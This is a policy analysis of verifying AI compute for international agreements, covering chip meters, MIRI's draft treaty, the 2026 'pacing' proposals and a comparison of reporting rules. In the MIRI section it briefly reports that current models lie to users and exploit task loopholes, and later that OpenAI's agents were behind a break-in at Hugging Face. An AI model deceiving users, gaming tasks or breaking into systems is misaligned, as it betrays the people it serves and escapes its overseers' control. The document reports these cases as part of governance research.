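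Electrical sensors are at an earlier stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks declared workloads against the current a chip draws, using measurements from an H200. A dataset it cites includes training hidden inside declared inference, the kind of cheating a treaty would need to detect. The method reveals little about a company's model, but results from one type of chip may not carry over to a large cluster with several types.

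### Meters built into chips

A meter in the chip would count operations directly. Ansari compares three designs:

- **Many small security blocks:** each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors and stops part of the chip when a usage allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take less than 1% of an H100's transistors.
- **A separate guard processor:** it sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all the instructions and data that pass between the chip and the outside.
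- **Existing performance counters:** the H100 already counts operations for debugging, so this is the cheapest option.

The existing counters are also the easiest to falsify, because an operator can reach them through the chip's control software, so they would suit a cooperative company better than a hostile government. The guard processor offers the strongest evidence, since it could record hashes of training data as well as the number of operations. But all the chip's traffic would pass through it, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down.

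A government laboratory could probably defeat the meter on a single chip by cutting the chip open. Doing that to thousands of chips would be impractical, and inspectors could see the damage. Ansari therefore wants meters that show evidence of tampering, which is more realistic than making them unbreakable. A flaw hidden in the chip's design would be much more dangerous, because every chip in the production run would have it.

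### Why the time estimates differ

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, found that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a data center that all sides could check, where computers would test confidential claims. The study deliberately assumes a hard case, in which developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules must cover even military and intelligence uses of AI.

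Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. They write that the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of development, but they expect that inspectors with enough physical access would make up for the missing technology. Harack and colleagues want methods that work where governments would be least willing to admit inspectors, so much of the difference between the two studies comes from how much access each expects.

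Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-level scale from deployable to speculative, and found that the tools most useful for a treaty, including chip meters, proof of training and built-in off-switches, are also the least mature. Ansari estimates that developing and widely deploying them would take six to eight years or more. Physical inspection is an exception, rated both ready and well suited to treaties. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so secret projects could be further along.

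Scher and Thiergart give a shorter estimate for the guard processor, with one to two years to develop it and about another year to produce it in quantity and fit it to existing chips. Ansari's total includes four years for wide deployment. Fitting hardware beside existing chips would avoid that wait, but inspectors would first have to find the chips, and a state could leave some undeclared.

The difference could be decisive because Ansari estimates that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes it possible to require meters, could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. Six to eight years from the April 2026 paper is 2032 to 2034. An agreement before then would have to rely mostly on declarations, factory records and inspectors, which are adequate for finding large undeclared stocks of chips but much weaker for showing which model a declared cluster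 is training.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Most of these proposals borrow from the IAEA, which checks states' accounts of their nuclear material using inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Chip registries would correspond to the accounts, and power monitoring roughly to environmental sampling. Shavit points out that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, much as the same chips can train a harmless or a dangerous model. Random checks also have a precedent in the START arms treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles in return for similar rights.

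AI chips are harder to detect than uranium, which is radioactive and can be found at a border with a detector. Inspectors can also measure uranium's enrichment later to learn how a state processed it. A chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it did before, so inspectors would depend on records or sensor data collected during the run.

Late detection is also more damaging with AI than with nuclear material. Inspectors can seal or remove uranium, but they cannot recover copied model weights by finding the original chips. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, whereas the amount of material needed for a bomb stays roughly constant. A treaty would therefore need a way to lower its thresholds without renegotiating everything, and each reduction would make hidden sites harder to find.

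Unlike uranium, each chip can carry a serial number and sign messages with its own key. This makes some checks cheaper than their nuclear equivalents but does not solve the political problem. Some chip proposals would let an outside authority shut down a data center remotely, whereas the IAEA depends on states' consent and cannot do this to a reactor. States that import chips are likely to object, even if several governments share control of the shutdown mechanism. Ansari also warns that nuclear institutions took decades to build and that an AI agreement might not have that long.

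### The US–China paper and first steps

Some American and Chinese researchers are already working on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026), by twelve authors from China, the United States and elsewhere, uses lessons from the two countries' past cooperation to examine what they could verify. It starts by turning broad goals into specific claims that an outsider can check. One of Amodo's examples of such a claim is that a given set of chips is running only inference and no training. Xi's call for AI to remain under human control is too broad to check in this way.

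Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches: oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections would presumably count as oversight, repeated computation as proof, and network sensors or chip meters as infrastructure. They also want research on verification tools that both countries can trust. They caution that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and companies. The paper does not bind either government, but it gives the official dialogue a practical subject that both sides can discuss without revealing their total compute.

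Technical proof also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay from Tsinghua University, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and for cryptography that proves such facts without exposing weights or data. These records concern a model's behavior more than the size of a cluster, but similar tools could verify both.

Testing verification tools would be a sensible first step because it needs no treaty. Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a research site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat such tools. The team publishes its results, including failures. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In a comparable exercise for compute, each country could hide a training run among declared inference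 jobs and let the other try to find it. The exercise would have to include Huawei's chips, because the pilots and measurements described here all use Nvidia hardware.

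## A draft treaty that would register clusters and cap training

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban large training runs and put nearly every AI cluster in the member countries under inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its fifteen articles, with the reasons and precedents for each. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and used principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

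### Why the drafters want a halt

The treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can adjust a model's billions of weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts. Several companies still aim to build AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task, and AI that automates AI research could shorten the time to prevent a disaster. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed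 people at everything. The survey is evidence that many researchers share this worry, but it cannot establish that their estimates are right.

The halt would have to be international because, by their estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. They also want it to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterward governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. The halt could last decades, until researchers had a long record of solving AI safety problems.

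### The limits and the reasons for them

The treaty would require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and would set three limits on training. The times below assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| Over 10^23 FLOP | Banned for further training of existing models | 6 months | 42 minutes |
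| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | 5 years | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times for 16 H100s because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. By their estimate, the chips would reach the first limit in 7.3 days and the last in two years. The treaty counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower the total by changing the bit length.

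The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's upper threshold and a hundredth of the figure in California and New York. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They set the limit below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 algorithms, to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24 FLOP), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24) all exceed the limit, and 50 to 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. The leading models of late 2026 presumably exceed it by far.

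People could keep using models already above the cap, since governments cannot recall weights that developers have published. Governments can still prevent large modifications. The draft treaty's limit on modifications, 10^23 FLOP, is about 0.3% of the estimated compute used to train Llama 3 405B, far below the one-third threshold in the European guidelines.

The draft treaty would monitor training runs starting at 10^22 FLOP. Models trained with about this much compute have so far appeared harmless, and a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. Monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also let officials see whether developers were getting more capability out of the same compute.

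The draft treaty sets the registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. They fill two servers and draw about 22 kilowatts with cooling. The threshold is far below the 759 chips at which the November export rule applies, and a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 processors is about eleven times the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find, though they might lower it to eight.

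### What owners and developers would have to do

Each country would register its clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely.

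The 120-day deadline conflicts with the plan in the paper's appendix. That plan starts with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then reaches those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest registrable clusters only in the second year. The slower schedule is more believable because Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite hard to find.

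A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code, the training data and an estimate of total compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. A Brazilian university that wanted to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP, for example, would need permission from both countries and could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty would allow exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

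Inspectors would check the chips with the kinds of tools described in the previous section. If those tools could not give enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off.

With a cap this low, even small hidden clusters matter. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Their claim that the treaty would be technically sufficient if adopted now therefore depends heavily on supply records and informants.

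### An executive council of two

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and maintain the technical rules. Its director-general could change the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

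All other members could propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only the council could adopt amendments. Scher and colleagues defend this by pointing out that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that a small council can act quickly. This is a realistic view of power, but countries such as Malaysia would have as little say over the treaty as they have over American export rules.

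The vetoes also weaken checks on the two most important members. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies to monitor the other, supplemented by all the data the technical body collects.

### Sanctions, force and states outside the treaty

If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would allow cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military strikes on AI facilities, which it calls "Protective Actions." A member could take such action on its own against any country, inside or outside the treaty, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The member taking action would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop,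 and the council would review the action afterward. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

This is the most dangerous part of the draft. The treaty treats any unauthorized training run above the cap as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP could give a country a legal argument for an airstrike. The action would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but if the United States or China took it, that country could veto a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force to stop weapons programs, and that written rules would make the deterrent and its limits clearer.

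States outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although the drafters mention ending that too. One objection is that some outsider would build superintelligence anyway. MIRI answers that a coalition controlling chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect such projects. This is plausible as long as China joins and advanced chips come from only a few places.

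A country that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its registered clusters and chipmaking equipment. No one could realistically make the United States or China do this. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear treaty despite sanctions, and mention switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters. But the switches would also give each country a way to damage the other's economy.

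### Lost benefits, surveillance and concentrated power

The treaty would halt progress in general-purpose AI, including progress that could help science and medicine. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and investors and the end of the American lead. They argue that existing models could keep running and developers could still build specialized systems. This argument is weaker the more the expected benefits depend on more capable general models.

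The treaty would extend surveillance to people as well as chips, because it restricts research that would make AI training more efficient. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked in restricted areas, track their employment and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 researchers, though about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. As precedents, they cite resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and legal limits on publishing nuclear research. They acknowledge that US courts have never settled whether the government may classify privately produced nuclear information. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same constitutional question in a much larger field.

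A government could abuse these powers, and the treaty would make that easier by concentrating chips in buildings the government already watches. The drafters think having no treaty would be worse, because between one and ten people might then control a superintelligence. That comparison assumes someone is likely to build one fairly soon. For anyone who doubts this, the treaty would add surveillance to prevent a remote danger.

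The MIRI draft would cover military clusters, so it is more complete on this point than Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, which leaves out military AI altogether. At sensitive sites, however, foreign inspectors could have less physical access, and automated instruments would do more of the checking. The drafters concede that this unequal treatment could seem unfair, and a military site would be an obvious place to hide a forbidden run.

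### Falling compute needs

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10^24 cap could match an earlier run of 10^26 after a little over four years. The registration threshold would have to fall just as quickly, from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one after three years, when inspectors would be monitoring individual chips. This is the drafters' main reason for restricting research, which they say is normally a bad idea.

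Research controls would probably slow this trend without stopping it, since a few people with ordinary computers can work on algorithms. Any registration threshold is also less effective if developers spread training over many small sites. The technical body could lower the thresholds, but each reduction would affect more people with no interest in superintelligence.

### The weaker requests of 2026

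On July 28, 2026, over 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. The signatories thus want the ability to slow down, whereas the MIRI draft would impose a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

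The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the July break-in at Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society could prepare, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

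1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work, including its training processes.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety work. Scher and colleagues doubt that even five years would be enough. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI followed. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but expected companies to hold back finished capabilities rather than slow their research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A training cap would not let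 companies do this.

The MIRI draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. In arguing for pacing, Amodei wrote that AI progress had sped up since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, the draft's reason for exempting existing models no longer holds, and a treaty signed now would have to monitor inference too, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

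Amodei's follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large and that companies can build it safely. He proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi responded that the first argument seems to concern a pause by the United States alone, and asked Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everyone. An agreement on MIRI's terms would include China, so Amodei's case against it would rest mostly on AI's benefits and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

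### Government responses and the first stages

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Global Times had some basis for its suspicion, because Amodei also supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The MIRI draft would be less open to this criticism, since it gives China a veto and the same inspection data as the United States, but Trump's objection applies to it even more strongly.

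Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and they outlined stages toward it, starting with disclosure. In the first stage, the two countries would make limited declarations about AI hardware and research ways to verify them. In the second, they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the locations and capacities of the data centers. They would also notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. They would begin negotiating a cap only in the third stage. The second stage would cover much of what Biden's order required American companies to report, but each government would be giving the information to a rival.

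## How the ten cases compare

The ten cases differ most in who must report. Some put the duty on the company that owns the chips, others on the company that runs the building or trains the model. At a large AI site, these are often different companies.

| Case and status | Who reports what | Threshold | Who receives it | Who checks it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (repealed) | Owners: location and speed of clusters. Developers: training runs, security and test results | 10^20 FLOP/s; 10^26 operations | Commerce Department, in confidence | No independent check planned | Legal proceedings |
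| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers: training compute | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, not public | AI Office, which can test models | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers: safety plans and incidents, but no compute figure | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Plans are public, incident reports go to the state | No stated check on the compute count | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
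| Energy reports: EU directive (in force) and California AB 1577 (from January 2027) | Operators: power capacity and energy use | 500 kW; 10 MW | EU database and California Energy Commission; public only as totals | Public authorities | Left to national law in the EU |
| Securities filings (in force) | Companies with public shares or bonds: leases, debts and guarantees | Whatever is material to investors | Public | Auditors and the SEC | Penalties and lawsuits |
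| US export rule (in force) | Foreign data centers: who owns their customers | 12,000,000 TPP for companies from listed countries | Chip suppliers, and BIS on request; not public | Chip suppliers | Loss of US chips |
| Chip Security Act (awaiting passage) | Sellers: chips that may have been diverted | Any covered chip | Commerce Department, not public | Audits, company statements or location signals | Probably those for export violations |
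| Malaysian data center bill (expected in 2027) | Operators: chip imports, electricity use and location | Not yet known | Malaysian government, perhaps with a public registry | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Epoch AI's database (voluntary) | Researchers: estimates of power, chips and users | About 100 MW of IT power in the US | Public | Anyone with the same images and permits | None |
| MIRI's draft treaty (proposed) | Owners: every chip. Developers: code, data and compute of planned runs | 16 H100-equivalents; 10^22 FLOP | Treaty bodies, not public | American and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions, seizure of chips or military strikes |

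Securities rules are the only ones in force that regularly give the public information about individual sites. Epoch AI also does this, but it cannot compel disclosure.

### The thresholds on one scale

The thresholds are in megawatts, TPP, FLOP/s and FLOP, and the next table converts them all to H100s. A limit on power, speed or TPP is divided by the corresponding figure for one H100. A limit on training compute can't be converted to a number of chips without assuming a training time, so the table shows how many H100s would reach it in 30 days at 16 bits and 40% utilization. One H100 does about 10^21 FLOP in that time.

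The table also includes two limits from the repealed AI Diffusion Rule. One was the quota for a whole country. The other let suppliers send a single recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under a license exception, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

| Threshold | H100s |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act: any covered chip | 1 |
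| Draft treaty: approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP | 10 |
| Draft treaty: registration of clusters | 16 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models, 10^23 FLOP | 98 |
| EU energy directive: 500 kW of computing equipment | 390 |
| Proposed EIA survey: 1 MW | 700 |
| US export rule: 12,000,000 TPP | 759 |
| Draft treaty: ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP | 980 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: 26,900,000 TPP per recipient a year | 1,700 |
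| California AB 1577: 10 MW | 7,000 |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP | 9,800 |
| Warner's bill: 25 MW | 18,000 |
| H.R. 9183: 50 MW | 36,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: quota for a middle-group country | 50,000 |
| Executive Order 14110: 10^20 FLOP/s at 8 bits | 50,500 |
| Epoch AI's database: 100 MW of IT power | 79,000 |
| California, New York and Executive Order 14110: 10^26 operations | 98,000 |
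| Executive Order 14110: 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits | 101,000 |

Some of this spread is reasonable, because a grid planner has to track smaller sites than someone looking for frontier training runs. The training figures also depend heavily on the assumed 30-day run. A developer that trains for 90 days could reach 10^26 FLOP with about 33,000 H100s, so a company can cross the training threshold without having a cluster near the order's limit.

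### One site, two answers

Suppose a financing company owns a data center and its 70,000 H100s, a cloud firm operates them, and a model developer rents all the H100s. Including cooling, the site draws about 98 MW.

The cluster's peak speed is about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1.4 × 10^20 at 8 bits. Executive Order 14110 set its limit at 10^20 but didn't specify a bit length, so the owner could reasonably have argued that it didn't have to report the cluster, and the Commerce Department could reasonably have argued that it did. The order referred to the theoretical maximum speed for AI training, which suggests using the 8-bit figure if a developer can train its model at 8 bits and the 16-bit figure if it can't.

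The export regulations avoid this problem by using TPP, which is about 1.1 billion for the site at either bit length. If the order's drafters had used TPP, they would have had to convert 10^20 FLOP/s into a limit of either 800 million (at 8 bits) or 1.6 billion (at 16 bits). The site would have exceeded the lower limit but not the higher one.

A method also has to define where a site ends. If the owner split the chips equally between two halls 15 km apart, neither hall would have reached the order's threshold, even at 8 bits. Each would draw about 49 MW, so H.R. 9183 might not cover either. But the November export rule would count the halls together if they were linked.

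It was also unclear which company would have filed. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes the 2024 proposal as covering those "acquiring or possessing" large clusters. Here the financing company acquired the cluster and the cloud firm arguably possesses it. BIS might have received two reports on one cluster and counted it twice, or received none if each company expected the other to file.

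### The site in California, the EU and Malaysia

Moving the site changes the duties of the cloud firm and the chip supplier:

| Location | Cloud firm | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|
| California | Reports energy and capacity to the state, and water use to its water supplier | Needs no export license |
| EU | Reports energy, water and server capacity to the EU database, and gives customer records to the chip supplier | Needs a license if companies from listed countries rent over 12,000,000 TPP |
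| Malaysia | Gives customer records to the chip supplier, and would report chips and electricity under the planned law | Needs a license for new shipments, with an exemption for American recipients |

The other two companies' duties depend much less on the site's location. The financing company files accounts with the SEC if it sells securities to the American public, wherever the building is. The developer has to notify the European Commission if it offers a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in the EU, wherever it trained the model. This site could reach that threshold in about four days. A developer that trained such a model in Frankfurt but sold it only in Asia would not have to notify the Commission. The main duties in California or New York would apply only if the developer had $500 million in revenue and trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which would take about six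 weeks at this site.

If the tenant were Chinese, the 1.1 billion TPP at the site in the EU or Malaysia would be 92 times the export rule's limit. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That is just under the 50% at which BIS's older provision treats a Chinese company as the main remote user. But 49% of this site is 34,300 H100s, and one Chinese company renting them would have 45 times the new limit, so a cloud firm that had followed Nvidia's policy exactly could still need a license by February.

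The exemption for American recipients is also awkward to apply to the Malaysian site, which involves three companies. If the cloud firm were American and the financing company Singaporean, whether the exemption applied might depend on which of them BIS regarded as the recipient.

Malaysia's own government would learn very little about the site under the rules of late 2026. It requires no license to import AI chips and does not make data centers name their end users, although US-made AI chips have needed a permit to leave the country since July 2025. On December 1, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked Washington for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Such a list would help Malaysia start a register, but it would also make the register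 less useful for checking American export records, because any errors in the American figures would appear in both. For an independent check, Malaysian customs would have to record the imports separately.

The planned law would fill some of these gaps. Companies that want to build data centers would disclose who will operate them, where they are and how many GPUs they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). But the duty will cover only chips under US export controls, according to the minister in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The cloud firm at the imagined site would declare its 70,000 H100s, while a neighbor with chips outside those controls could declare none. An analyst told the newspaper that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that landlords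 who supply only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. The cloud firm, as the site's operator, at least knows its direct customer.

The US government could end up knowing more about this site in Malaysia than about the same site in California. In Malaysia, BIS would have the number of chips from license applications or monthly shipment reports, and could obtain records of who owns the customers. The Chip Security Act would add checks on where the chips are. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's view that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", which would not cover chips that stay in the country. In California, the state would know the site's power use and investors might know its rent, but no agency would routinely receive the number of chips or the name of the tenant.

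### Power, chips, training runs and money

If the owner replaced the site's H100s with Nvidia's B200s, the site would then exceed the order's limit even at 16 bits, but its energy report would look almost the same. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the B200's rated power as 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, and notes that neither chip necessarily draws that much in use. With the same allowances for servers and cooling, 100 MW would run about 50,000 B200s, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100.

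If the developer stopped training and used the site to serve customers, it would have no new training run to count, even though the site's power and chips had not changed. If the financing company sold the building with the lease in place, the sale might appear only in securities filings.

Chips are probably the best basis for a general register, because their number and type limit what anyone can train and do not depend on how busy the site is. Power is better used to check a register than to replace one. Training compute is closest to what a safety regulator wants to know, but there is no figure until someone has planned a training run, and that figure depends on the developer's own accounting. Financial filings can reveal a site years before it opens, but they have no common unit for its size.

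### Reports that somebody can check

A false report is much easier to catch when another company has its own record of the same fact. The utility has meter readings for the site, Nvidia has invoices for the chips, and both parties to the lease have a copy. The cloud firm's bills show how many chip-hours the developer used. But the EU bases its strictest duties on training compute, which outsiders are least able to confirm because developers can calculate it without using chip-hours.

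Of the disclosures now required, audited securities filings are the most thoroughly checked. The draft treaty would go much further by using on-site inspectors. Under the export rule, a chip supplier has a strong reason to doubt a data center's customer list but few ways to check it. Katten recommends that data centers put audit, suspension and termination rights into customer contracts, which would at least let the cloud firm investigate.

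Independent researchers might not help with this site, because it has about 89 MW of IT power, a little under the level at which Epoch AI normally adds an American site to its database.

### Fines and the loss of chips

At 2025 prices, 70,000 H100s cost about $2.2 billion. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.05% of that. Warner's bill would allow penalties of up to $36.5 million a year for false energy reports, or about 1.7% of the chips' cost. The EU's penalty can be much larger because it depends on turnover, and a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe $600 million.

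Losing access to chips can cost a company more than most fines, and investors react before officials impose a penalty. YTL Power, a Malaysian company whose data center business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in a few days in November 2026, according to The Straits Times. Investors were trying to estimate how much of YTL Power's business came from Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over chip exports, and BIS had not yet released its new rule. The US government later blacklisted several entities affiliated with Megaspeed, along with a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

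This kind of pressure also affects companies with no reporting duty. Katten advises lenders to examine export compliance before they lend and to treat violations as grounds for default. It also suggests that issuers of data center bonds consider describing the rule in their offering documents. The financing company in the example would then want the cloud firm's customer records almost as much as the chip supplier does, and bond investors would see some of the risk.

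A ban on new chips is a weaker threat against a site that is already full. If the owner plans no upgrade for four years, the ban has no effect until then, unless the owner has other sites. A fine can hurt the owner immediately if it has assets in the country that imposes the fine. Fines also suit false reports better, since an owner that lies convincingly keeps its chip supply. A sensible rule would stop deliveries to owners that refuse to answer and impose heavy fines, tied to turnover, on those that answer falsely.

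### What a full picture would take

No single rule would give a regulator a full picture of the site. A combination of five records would come close:

- the operator's energy report, with the location, peak power and starting date;
- the seller's record of each chip's type and serial number, with a later check that the chips are still there;
- the cloud firm's customer file, with the tenant's owners and its monthly chip-hours;
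- the developer's estimate of its training compute;
- the financing company's filings, with the owner of the site and the length of the lease.

A regulator can check much more by combining the records than by reading each one separately. Suppose the developer rents the whole site for six weeks and its notification declares a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator would see nothing odd in the notification alone. The seller's record of 70,000 H100s fits a load of 98 MW, so the chip count looks right. But the cloud firm's bills show 70 million chip-hours, and at 40% utilization the declared run needed only 21 million. The developer would have to explain the other 49 million.

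Combining the records would require a common identifier for each site and permission to share the data. For a European site, the energy data would be in the EU database, the compute estimate with the Commission, and the customer records with a chip supplier under US jurisdiction. Secrecy rules could prevent the records from being combined even when one government holds several of them.

The developer might say that the other 49 million chip-hours went to customers' queries, and the regulator could not disprove this from the five records. It would need network data or a repeated sample of the jobs to find out whether some of that work was training. The records also would not show how capable or dangerous the resulting model was, or whether somebody had copied its weights to another site.

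If a defense ministry took over the building and its chips, even the energy reports could stop, because of the exemptions in the EU directive and AB 1577.
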